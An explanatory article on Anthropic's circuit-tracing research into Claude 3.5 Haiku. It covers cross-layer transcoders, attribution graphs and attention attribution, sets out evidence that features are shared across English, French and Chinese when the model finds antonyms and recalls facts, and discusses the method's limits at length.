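# Circuit-tracing evidence for features shared across languages in Claude models

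## How circuit tracing works and the question it was used to answer

Circuit tracing is a method for identifying the internal steps a language model takes from a given text to the next word it produces. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it in March 2025 with case studies of one of those models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One case study examines how the model completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Its developers did not know how it does this, because a language model's procedures form during training on large amounts of text, rather than being written by hand, and are stored as numbers that people cannot simply read.

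The model could contain a separate process for each language, so that a French question would use components that play no part in English. Alternatively, one process could serve every language, with language-specific parts only at the input and output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the research, describes these options as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running side by side, or some core common to both. A model could also combine the two, and the balance could differ between models. If the core is common, what a model learns from English text may also be available when it answers in Chinese.

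Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired it from its own platforms on 19 February 2026 and recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The circuit-tracing research appeared in two papers, both dated 27 March 2025 and largely the work of the same people. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and evaluates it, mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, on subjects ranging from rhyme and arithmetic to refusals. The language experiments are in this second paper.

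By early 2025, other researchers had found parts of an answer. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier reports of neurons and features that respond to the same concept in several languages, and a series of studies suggesting that models handle input and output in language-specific ways but share processing in between. Researchers disagreed about how much that shared processing favours English. Some work on grammar had gone further and found overlapping circuits across languages. But it was still largely unknown which components activate which others, and how these interactions produce a French word when the question is in French. Finding a unit that is active on both "small" and "petit" doesn't settle this, because the unit might contribute nothing to the answer.

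### Neurons, features and transcoders

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the usual design for a language model. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. For each token in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers that starts as a fixed code for that token, called its embedding, and changes as it passes through a stack of layers.

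Each layer typically has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the end of "the opposite of small is" can depend on the word "small". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately, using a large bank of simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to each position's list of numbers, a running total called the residual stream. Because earlier contributions stay in the total, a component in layer 3 can directly affect one in layer 12.

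Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. This makes it hard to tell from single neurons whether a model uses the same concepts across languages. If a neuron is active on both an English text and its French translation, the two texts may share a concept inside the model, or the neuron may be responding to unrelated concepts in each.

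To get around the problem, researchers train an auxiliary network on the activations of the model under study. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the general method in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source version. The auxiliary network has many more units than inputs, often at least 32 times as many, and training encourages only a few units to be active at once. Those units are the features. A feature often responds to one interpretable concept, such as a specific word, a sentiment or a step of reasoning. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and check which output tokens it makes more likely. They then use their judgement to choose a label, sometimes with help from another language model.

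The best-known network of this kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs a model's activations at one place from a few active features. These features show what the model represents there, but they are less useful for following a computation. The path from a feature in one layer to a feature in a later one runs through the MLP, where each feature combines many neurons and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explored a variant called a transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. A transcoder stands in for the MLP's step of the computation, so its features can be used to trace a path across the MLP without working through each neuron's nonlinear function.

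### The cross-layer transcoder

Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A feature in a CLT takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This design could make circuits much simpler, according to the 2024 post that introduced the idea in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability.

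The CLT shortens paths by collapsing repeated features. Models often carry the same information through many layers, amplifying it on the way, and a separate transcoder for each layer shows this as a long chain of near-identical features. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" as an example. With per-layer transcoders, their graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features; the CLT reduced all of these to features in layer 1. In a pair of graphs for a single prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. However, collapsing a chain also hides any real interactions along it.

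Two equations define the CLT. The first, the encoder, gives the activations of the features at layer $\ell$:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer and $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ a matrix of learned weights, with one row for each feature. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values as they are, which is why most features are inactive at any given moment. The second equation, the decoder, gives the CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$:

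$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum covers layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce both the squared difference between the estimate $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, summed over all layers, and a penalty that grows with feature activity.

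Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, and its training took about 16 billion tokens. On average 235 of its features are active on a token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a good part of what the MLPs do. For the 18-layer model they also tried running the whole system with CLT features in place of the MLPs. The most likely next token then agreed with the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. (They had left out tokens that the model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the test was harder than ordinary text.)

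### The local replacement model and its edges

A substitute that differs from the original model half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It uses CLT features in place of the MLPs and adds a correction at every layer and token position, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate. These corrections, called error nodes, represent the part of the computation that the features fail to reconstruct, and nobody can interpret them. Larger dictionaries shrink them, but only up to a point. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread estimated that transcoders would probably need an "astronomical" number of features to capture all of a model's computation.

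The local replacement model also keeps two things fixed at their values from the original model's run on the same prompt. The first is the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much information moves from each position to each other position. The second is the normalisation denominators, the factors by which the model divides the residual stream to control its size. With the corrections in place, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't show that the two models compute the output in the same way.

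The attribution graph is a map of this local model for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, each at a particular token position, along with the embeddings of the input tokens, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ gives the direct effect of one on the other. When the source is a feature, the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

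where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ a weight that is constant for the prompt. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a feature for smallness has an activation of 2.0, and the weight from it to some later feature is 0.3. The edge is then 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the smallness feature contributes 0.6 to the input of the later one. If the only other source has an activation of 1.0 and a weight of −0.2, it contributes −0.2, and the total is 0.4. Should the later feature's threshold lie at 0.1, it becomes active at 0.4. In a real graph the edges into a feature add up in the same way, only there are far more of them.

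The weight comes from the networks themselves:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The decoder vector on the left is what the source feature adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and the encoder vector on the right is the pattern the target responds to. The matrix $J$ between them carries a change from the source's layer and position ($\ell$, $c_s$) to the target's ($\ell_t$, $c_t$), along every path that passes only through attention and the residual stream. The sum covers every layer before the target's that the source contributes to. One backward pass from a target gives all the edges into it.

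All this depends on freezing the attention patterns. An attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, first compares the contents of one position with those of others and turns the results into weights, called the attention pattern. It then multiplies the information at those positions by a fixed matrix and copies it in proportion to the weights. If the pattern could change, a stronger smallness feature would alter both the information available and the share of it that the head copies. Doubling the activation could then triple the effect or cancel it, so there would be no single weight to put in the formula. With the pattern held at its values on the prompt, the head only multiplies by constants. Doubling the activation in the invented example from 2.0 to 4.0 then doubles the effect from 0.6 to 1.2. Fixing the denominators removes the other source of nonlinearity outside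 the MLPs, and the CLT features replace the MLPs, so the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold.

Each graph applies to only one prompt, because attention patterns, and therefore the weights, differ between prompts. The graph shows that information moved from the word "small" to the end of the sentence, but because the attention patterns are frozen, it doesn't explain why attention moved it there, and the antonym task depends on such a step.

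### From a graph to a tested hypothesis

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers estimate how much each node influences the output through all possible paths. They take the absolute size of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $M$ is the table of these rescaled edges, then

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

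adds up the paths of every length between any two nodes ($I$ is the identity matrix). The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so a path over two edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. By default the researchers keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output and then, among the edges that remain, those that account for roughly 98%. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Hundreds of nodes can still be left, and Anthropic puts the human effort needed to make sense of a graph at a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words.

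Much of that effort goes into grouping features by hand. Several features in a graph often play the same role, and the researchers combine them into a supernode. In one test case in *Circuit Tracing*, the 18-layer model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different spellings and contexts, but only its initial D matters for the acronym. All three also have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that covered the range of cases they needed. The diagrams in both papers, with a dozen or so labelled boxes, therefore depend on many choices by people who know what the prompt is about.

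Such a diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by setting chosen features in that model to new values and observing what changes downstream. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the procedure with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer. There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened while those for naming a capital stayed largely unchanged, as the graph predicted. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features that were active in a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". They had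 fixed the labels and groupings before measuring any of these effects, which makes it less likely that they fitted the explanation to the results.

### Comparing one prompt in several languages

The language study follows the same pattern, but changes the prompt's language instead of the city. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same prompt in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". They split the task into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (the word "small") and the language of the answer, and computed a graph for each prompt.

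The graphs can be compared because they all use the same CLT, with the same 30 million features for every language. The CLT was trained without labels for concepts or languages. A feature is shared if it is active on text with the same meaning in several languages. It is language-specific if it is active in only one language or a few related ones, or if it promotes output in them. If Claude 3.5 Haiku ran a separate process for each language, the features that lead from "petit" to its opposite in the French graph should be missing from the Chinese graph. If it ran one shared process with language-specific input and output stages, the same features should appear in the middle of all the graphs, with most differences near the input and output.

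The comparison can miss some sharing because a CLT tends to divide one concept among many narrow features, a problem known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became even narrower as the CLT grew. Similarly, two languages could rely on one mechanism that the CLT has split into different features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the amount of generalisation they detect across prompts as a lower bound.

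## What the graphs show for "the opposite of small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three prompts with identical meaning:

| Language | Prompt | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| English | The opposite of "small" is " | big, or large |
| French | Le contraire de "petit" est " | grand |
| Chinese | "小"的反义词是" | the Chinese word for "big" |

For English, Lindsey and colleagues give "big" as the completion in their text but "large" as the top prediction in their diagram. The difference doesn't affect the analysis, because both words are correct and the same group of features promotes both. Each prompt ends right after an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer. Since a graph explains the choice of a single token, one graph can cover the whole task.

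The researchers found very similar circuits behind all three answers. They reduced each graph to a diagram of six supernodes, which are hand-made groups of features. Three of them, "small", "antonym" and "say large", contain shared features and appear in every diagram. The other three have a separate version for each language. In the French diagram, they are the French word for "opposite", the opening quotation mark in French text, and "say large" in French.

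### From "small" to "large"

At the word "small", "petit" or "小", a set of features becomes active in the model's early layers. Many seem to respond only to the word itself, but some appear to capture its meaning as a size. These have the most influence on the answer and make up the "small" supernode. The same supernode appears in all three diagrams, although the three words share no tokens.

The word for "opposite" ("opposite", "contraire" or "反义词") first activates language-specific features, which then activate the shared antonym features. The antonym features are in the middle layers at the last position in the prompt, the opening quotation mark, and become active just before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective. They represent the operation in this task, and the size features represent the operand.

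The antonym features then lead to the shared "say large" features, which promote words for "large" in more than one language. The graphs show which features are active before and after this step, but they can't show the step itself, because it happens through a change in where attention heads attend and the graphs hold attention patterns fixed. Lindsey and colleagues draw the link as a dotted line, and a later analysis of attention examined it directly.

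Other features track the language. They are also active on the final quotation mark, but in the first few layers. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in French text and others to the beginning of a French document, and both kinds have English and Chinese counterparts. The French prompt uses the same style of quotation marks as the English one, rather than guillemets, so these features must identify the language from the surrounding words.

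The two lines of processing meet at the output. Shared "say large" features supply the concept, the language features supply the language, and together they activate a language-specific output feature. In the French graph this is "say large" in French, which promotes "grand". (In English, the link from the quotation mark to the output is less direct, one of several signs that the model treats English as a default.)

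Lindsey and colleagues describe the result as a combination of language-invariant and language-equivariant circuits. Invariant parts, such as the antonym features, stay the same across languages, while equivariant parts change with the language but keep their role. For example, French text activates the French quotation-mark feature, Chinese text activates the Chinese one, and each leads to output in its own language. The diagrams therefore rule out completely separate processes for this task, at least as far as the CLT features can represent it. They also show a good deal of language-specific processing both before and after the shared features.

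### The French graph in more detail

The researchers also published a fuller version of the French graph. In it, the word "contraire" reaches the model as two tokens, "contr" and "aire", neither of which means "opposite" by itself. The model has to combine them before it can use the word's meaning, a step researchers call detokenisation. In the graph, the two tokens lead to features for the French word, and from there to shared features for the idea of an antonym. Near the output, the model has to turn a concept back into a particular token.

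Lindsey and colleagues saw this overall shape in most of the prompts they studied, including many unrelated to translation. Paths usually start at features for particular tokens, pass through more abstract features, and end at features that promote particular tokens. Language-specific features at the two ends are therefore partly expected in any graph, since the tokens themselves belong to a language. Only a comparison across languages could show that the abstract features in the middle are the same.

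The French graph also contains a shared group that the simpler diagrams omit, which the researchers label "predict size". It has a weaker effect than the other groups, and its label suggests that it favours words for sizes in general, without choosing between them. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 18-layer research model both have features that work this way on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found that when the 18-layer model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one path from the word "sport" raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports, while a separate path from Jordan's name raises basketball and lowers football. "Predict size" would correspond to the path from "sport", but this is an interpretation of the label, and the researchers don't test it.

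French quotation-mark features are present, as expected. But the fuller graph suggests that the model also picks up the language from other words in the prompt, so the single "quote" box in the simple diagram stands for cues spread across the prompt. The model seems to commonly store this kind of information on punctuation. For example, in the case study on rhyming poems, candidate rhymes for the next line are active on the line break before it.

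Even the fuller graph is a simplification, and its layout can mislead. A feature's height in this paper represents the length of the longest path to it from the input tokens, whereas in most published graphs of this kind it represents the feature's layer. So a shared feature halfway up the graph is not necessarily in the middle of the model. To find where sharing is strongest, researchers have to look at the features' layers directly, which Lindsey and colleagues did in a separate measurement on translated paragraphs.

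They describe the circuits in other languages as broadly similar to the French one, but give only the French one this closer treatment.

### Why the researchers call the features shared

Some of the evidence comes from feature visualisations, the passages from public datasets that the researchers read to label each feature. These include passages that activate the feature most strongly and others that activate it less. In the Dallas case study, for example, one of the features for "capital" was most active on the Turkish "başkenti", the Hindi "राजधानी", the Indonesian "ibu kota" and a garbled German "Hauptstadt", which all roughly mean "capital city". The visualisations for features in the antonym graphs' multilingual supernodes also cover many languages.

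Lindsey and colleagues counted 27 features in the multilingual supernodes. Of these, 20 (74%) are active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appear in the pruned graphs for all three. The researchers note that the set of influential features "varies quite a bit by prompt".

These figures are compatible because a feature can be active without contributing much to the answer, and pruning removes features with little influence. In an invented example, a feature for small size has an activation of 1.5 on every prompt. In the French graph it accounts for 2% of the influence on the answer, so pruning keeps it. In the Chinese graph other features have most of the influence and this one accounts for 0.05%, so pruning removes it. The feature therefore counts towards the 20 but not the 10.

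The 10 features that appear in all three graphs must be among the 20 that are active on all three prompts, because a graph includes only features active on its prompt. The other 10 of those 20 are missing from at least one graph. The remaining 7 features are inactive on at least one prompt, even though the researchers labelled them multilingual based on their visualisations.

The count of 20 measures shared representation, meaning that the same units respond to the same content. The count of 10 is more relevant to whether the languages share a process, because it covers the units that contribute to the answer. But it also depends on the cut-off the researchers chose for pruning. A feature can do the same work in two languages and still be missing from one graph because its influence there is slightly below the cut-off. The count of 20, by contrast, includes features with a negligible effect.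 Ameisen and colleagues also warn that small activations are often polysemantic, so a feature that is weakly active on the Chinese prompt could be responding to something unrelated. Probably between 10 and 20 of these features matter in all three languages.

The 27 features come from supernodes that the researchers had already labelled multilingual. The total therefore excludes language-specific features, so neither figure measures how much of the whole computation the languages share. The counts check the multilingual label, and about a quarter of the features fail that check on these prompts. Some of the failures may come from feature splitting rather than a real difference between the languages.

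### Three more sets of prompts

To see whether the pattern was peculiar to antonyms, the researchers compared graphs for three simple questions of fact, again in English, French and Chinese:

| English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt | Answer | Shared groups of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplants are the color | Les aubergines sont de couleur | 茄子的颜色是 | purple (French "violette") | eggplant, color, say purple |
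| The capital of Peru is | La capitale du Pérou est | 秘鲁的首都是 | Lima | Peru, capitals, say Lima |
| The chemical symbol for gold is | Le symbole chimique de l'or est | 黄金的化学符号是 | Au | gold, atomic symbols, say Au |

In each set, one group of features for the subject and another for the kind of fact lead to a third group that promotes the answer. All the features in the researchers' diagrams of these prompts are active in every language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that shared features perform the key semantic step, and report consistently seeing the same in other examples.

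The eggplant prompt is the strongest evidence of the three because its answer is a different word in each language. The answer to the gold prompt is "Au" in all of them, and the answer to the Peru prompt is "Lima" in both English and French. A feature that promotes "Au" could be active on all three gold prompts just because they require the same token. But that doesn't explain the shared features for gold and for atomic symbols, since the words for those differ between languages.

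In the graphs for these prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found that the nodes for shared features make up only 0.8% to 2.6% of all nodes, but between 10% and 58% of the paths pass through them, depending on the prompt and language. Even if the lowest share of paths is paired with the highest share of nodes, the share of paths is almost four times the share of nodes.

The contrast is less remarkable than it looks, because influence is usually concentrated in a few nodes, which is why pruning works, and the researchers picked these nodes for their importance. The result does show that some of the most important nodes are the same in three languages. The lower figure matters as much as the higher one. In at least one graph, 90% of the paths bypass the displayed nodes, and the researchers don't break down how much of that remainder is language-specific.

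### What selection and simplification leave out

All these graphs are successes that the researchers chose to present. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, though they say the figure is hard to quantify precisely. They describe their published cases as "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". Ameisen and colleagues list the English version of the antonym prompt among the simple prompts they used while developing their techniques, so it was not a fresh test of the method.

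It is less clear which way this selection biases the result. A graph counts as a success when people can read it, and a purely French circuit made of clear French features would be as readable as a shared one, so selecting for readability doesn't necessarily select for sharing. But it could, because a CLT has too few features to cover everything in the model, and a pattern that occurs in many languages appears in more of its training examples than one that occurs only in Chinese. The CLT might then learn shared features more reliably than language-specific ones, which would make graphs with a lot of sharing easier to read. The published cases can't settle this conjecture.

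Simplifying the graphs is another source of doubt. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether their hand-made supernodes are sensible. For the paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers also put the published graphs through an extra round of pruning, but first tagged nodes of interest so that the procedure would keep them. The features that support the explanation were therefore certain to appear in the interactive graphs.

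The researchers also did not measure how much of the answer a simplified diagram accounts for. Ameisen and colleagues say they left this out intentionally, because such diagrams omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting. In arithmetic, for example, they omit features that represent only that the prompt is about maths. This is reasonable for explaining a mechanism, but it matters more when the question is whether two languages share one, because the features a researcher omits as routine could include many that belong to a single language.

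Error nodes pose a similar problem. Because they have no incoming edges, nobody can trace where their contribution came from. Ameisen and colleagues measure this gap with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In a sample graph for the 18-layer model, which completed a sentence about interviews by telephone, the score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence came from error nodes. The problem was worse for a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the model's refusal.

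The published account of the antonym graphs gives no such score. If error nodes carry a substantial part of the French or Chinese computation, the graph would look the same whether that part was shared or language-specific. So the graphs can show that shared features contribute to the answer, but not that little else contributes.

### How closely a graph matches the model

The 50% agreement mentioned earlier was measured on the 18-layer model, using a replacement without error nodes, so it does not carry over directly to these graphs. The best CLT for that model has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, roughly half that of the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gives no reason to expect closer agreement in Haiku. The answer "grand" is not evidence that the French graph is right, because the error nodes guarantee that answer.

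Ameisen and colleagues offer better evidence on this point. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured how much the activity of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence shown in the graph for each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Graphs of this kind are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

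The graphs become less accurate as they span more layers. The researchers disturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. The antonym circuit runs from early features on "petit" to output features near the end of the model, so by this measure, individual links in it are more trustworthy than the claim that the whole chain works as drawn.

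The graphs also show only active features by default, so they omit features that have been suppressed. This matters because a model can reach an answer partly by suppressing alternatives. Explaining why the French prompt leads to "grand" rather than "large" might require knowing what suppresses the English word, and the French graph could lack that information.

### One prompt at a time

Later in 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind reviewed the method together after several groups had reimplemented it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the reimplementations reproduced many of the original findings, and they describe some limits that had become clearer with use. They confirm that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent to trace the important circuits.

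They also compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one particular run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. The antonym graphs record how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "small" to "large" three times. They don't show how it finds opposites in general, or whether it would use the same features for a rare adjective or one with no exact equivalent in Chinese. Researchers usually find a general procedure by studying many related prompts together. The three extra sets of prompts are a small step in that direction, but they involve different tasks, so they don't test the antonym mechanism any further.

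Transcoders can also "shatter" geometric structures in a model's internal space, according to the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information with few active features, but not for preserving how that information is arranged. They again use addition as an example. Other researchers have presented evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task don't recover the helix but instead contain "lookup table" features, each of which responds to certain combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9.

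Similarly, if the model placed "small" and "large" at two ends of a continuous scale, or represented French as a constant shift added to any concept, a CLT might turn either structure into a list of separate features. The list would still help predict the answer on a given prompt, but the number of common features would be a poor measure of what the languages share, because the languages would share the way the features are arranged. The antonym study provides no evidence for or against such a structure.

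Lindsey and colleagues anticipate much of this in the original paper. They present their cases as existence proofs, meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. They limit their claims to the specific examples, and add that even in those the model probably has other mechanisms they don't see. They also argue that such case studies are the best test of an interpretability method, because its value depends on what people discover with it.

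A single case of Claude 3.5 Haiku using the same features to answer in French and Chinese would refute the idea that it always keeps its languages apart, however many unreadable graphs the researchers set aside. It would not show how often this happens. The argument also depends on the graph accurately describing the original model, which Lindsey and colleagues tested by changing the features for the relation, the word and the language in the model itself. They give the most weight to the effects on the model's answers, which are simple to interpret and don't depend on how downstream features are labeled.

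## The attention step that turns small into large

The antonym graphs leave out the step that makes the answer an opposite. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the antonym features cause this step by changing where attention heads attend, which the graphs can't show because they hold attention patterns fixed. They acknowledged that the French circuit could be seen as a kind of "counterexample" to their method.

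Suppose the antonym features on the final quotation mark make an attention head attend to "petit", and the head then carries information from "petit" to the end of the prompt. The graph attributes that whole contribution to the features on "petit", which supply the information. The antonym features get no edge for directing the head there.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to explain where heads attend. Several of them had worked on the March papers, and they say that attribution graphs had been useless for many prompts because this information was missing. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name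 but not why it attended to that word rather than another.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions in the text. The position that receives information is called the query, and the position the information comes from is called the key. The score is

$$s = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream at the query and the key, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of learned weights that belongs to the head. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each side when the other stays the same. Doubling $x_q$ doubles the score, and so does doubling $x_k$.

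This makes it possible to divide the score into parts. Each side is approximately a sum of features, so $x_q$ can be written as $\sum_i a_i v_i + b + e_q$. Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is the vector that represents it, $b$ is a constant bias and $e_q$ is the error, the part that the features fail to reconstruct. Writing $x_k$ in the same way and multiplying out gives

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j \left(v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms that involve a bias or an error}$$

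where $a'_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key. This breakdown is called QK attribution. Each term in the sum belongs to one feature at the query and one at the key, and researchers can list the terms by size to see which pairs account for the score.

An invented example has two features on each side. At the query, an "opposite" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a French quotation-mark feature has an activation of 1.0. At the key, an "adjective" feature has an activation of 1.5 and a "small size" feature has an activation of 1.0. Each cell multiplies the two activations by the weight for that pair:

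| | "adjective" at the key (1.5) | "small size" at the key (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| **"opposite" at the query (2.0)** | 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 2.0 × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| **French quotation mark at the query (1.0)** | 1.0 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 1.0 × 1.0 × −0.1 = −0.1 |

The total score is 3.2, and three quarters of it comes from the "opposite" and "adjective" pair. Without the "opposite" feature, the score would be 0.2.

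To turn scores into an attention pattern, the head applies the exponential function to each score and divides each result by the sum of the results over all positions. If the only other position in the example has a score of 1.2, the head gives 88% of its attention to the adjective. Removing the "opposite" feature reduces this to 27%, as long as the other score doesn't depend on that feature. In a graph with frozen attention, the figure would stay at 88%.

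The competition between positions also limits QK attribution. The method explains a score, but a head may attend to a word mainly because something suppresses its attention to the other words. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative contributions at every position, but so far they have to search them by hand for the important ones. Many models also add information about word order only when they calculate the score, so this information isn't in the residual stream and features can't account for it.

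Real attention scores usually have several independent sources. When the aunt in the example is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". Part of the attention score on "Sue" comes from pairing a "Mary" feature at the query with a "token after Mary" feature at the key. Another part comes from pairing features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both the query and the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contribute little, so the head seems to combine two separate signals for attending to the same word.

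The general idea does not depend on Anthropic's models or features. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use a different method to divide attention scores in two openly available models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. They also find interpretable components, with high scores where the query and key match along a few directions.

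### Finding the heads that matter

A model has many heads, and most of them may have nothing to do with a given answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to each edge in a graph.

This is difficult with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because an edge can span many layers and the information can pass through a different head in each one. In a hypothetical model with 10 heads per layer, the information can pass through any one of the heads or none of them, which gives 11 options at each layer. Over five layers, a single edge has 11⁵ = 161,051 possible routes.

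To avoid this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between features in adjacent layers. No edge can then pass through a chain of heads. The part of an edge that runs through attention is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T}\, O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $s$ is the source feature, $t$ is the target feature, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are their positions. The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ determine what head $h$ reads at the source and writes at the target. The last factor is the share of its attention that the head gives to the source. Each term in the sum is the loading of one head. A head has a high loading if it attends to the source and also converts the source feature into something that resembles the target feature.

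This change makes the effect of one feature on another nonlinear, because SAEs don't replace the MLPs as a CLT does. The researchers therefore have to approximate an MLP's effect by its gradient, which describes how its output responds to a very small change in its input. The resulting edges may be hard to interpret or apply only to the exact prompt being traced. The attention term in the formula contains no MLP, so the problem mainly affects other parts of the graph.

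Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that avoid chains of heads by adding features for the attention layers. In both, reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs, so the team chose the SAEs despite the loss of linearity.

The SAE features are also a different set from the 30 million CLT features in the March graphs. An "opposite" feature from an SAE and an "antonym" feature from the CLT probably represent much the same concept, but the evidence is that people gave them similar labels.

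### Heads that invert meaning

Before this analysis, the researchers hypothesized that Claude 3.5 Haiku might perform the missing step with "opposite heads", attention heads that invert the meaning of what they carry. The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ can change the information a head moves, although most descriptions of attention treat the head as copying it. In a simplified model, two numbers could represent a word's meaning, the first for how large the thing is and the second for whether the word describes size at all. "Small" would be (−1, 1). A head that multiplies the first number by −1 and leaves the second unchanged would write (1, 1), which is "large".

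The 2024 LessWrong post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* gave some earlier evidence for heads like this in other models. It describes heads whose matrices appear to reverse certain directions without stretching them. Other directions might carry over the category that two opposites share, such as cardinal directions for "north" and "south". But an attempt to isolate and manipulate the reversed directions was inconclusive. The heads also seemed to convert words from the model's input form to its output form, which made the reversal harder to isolate.

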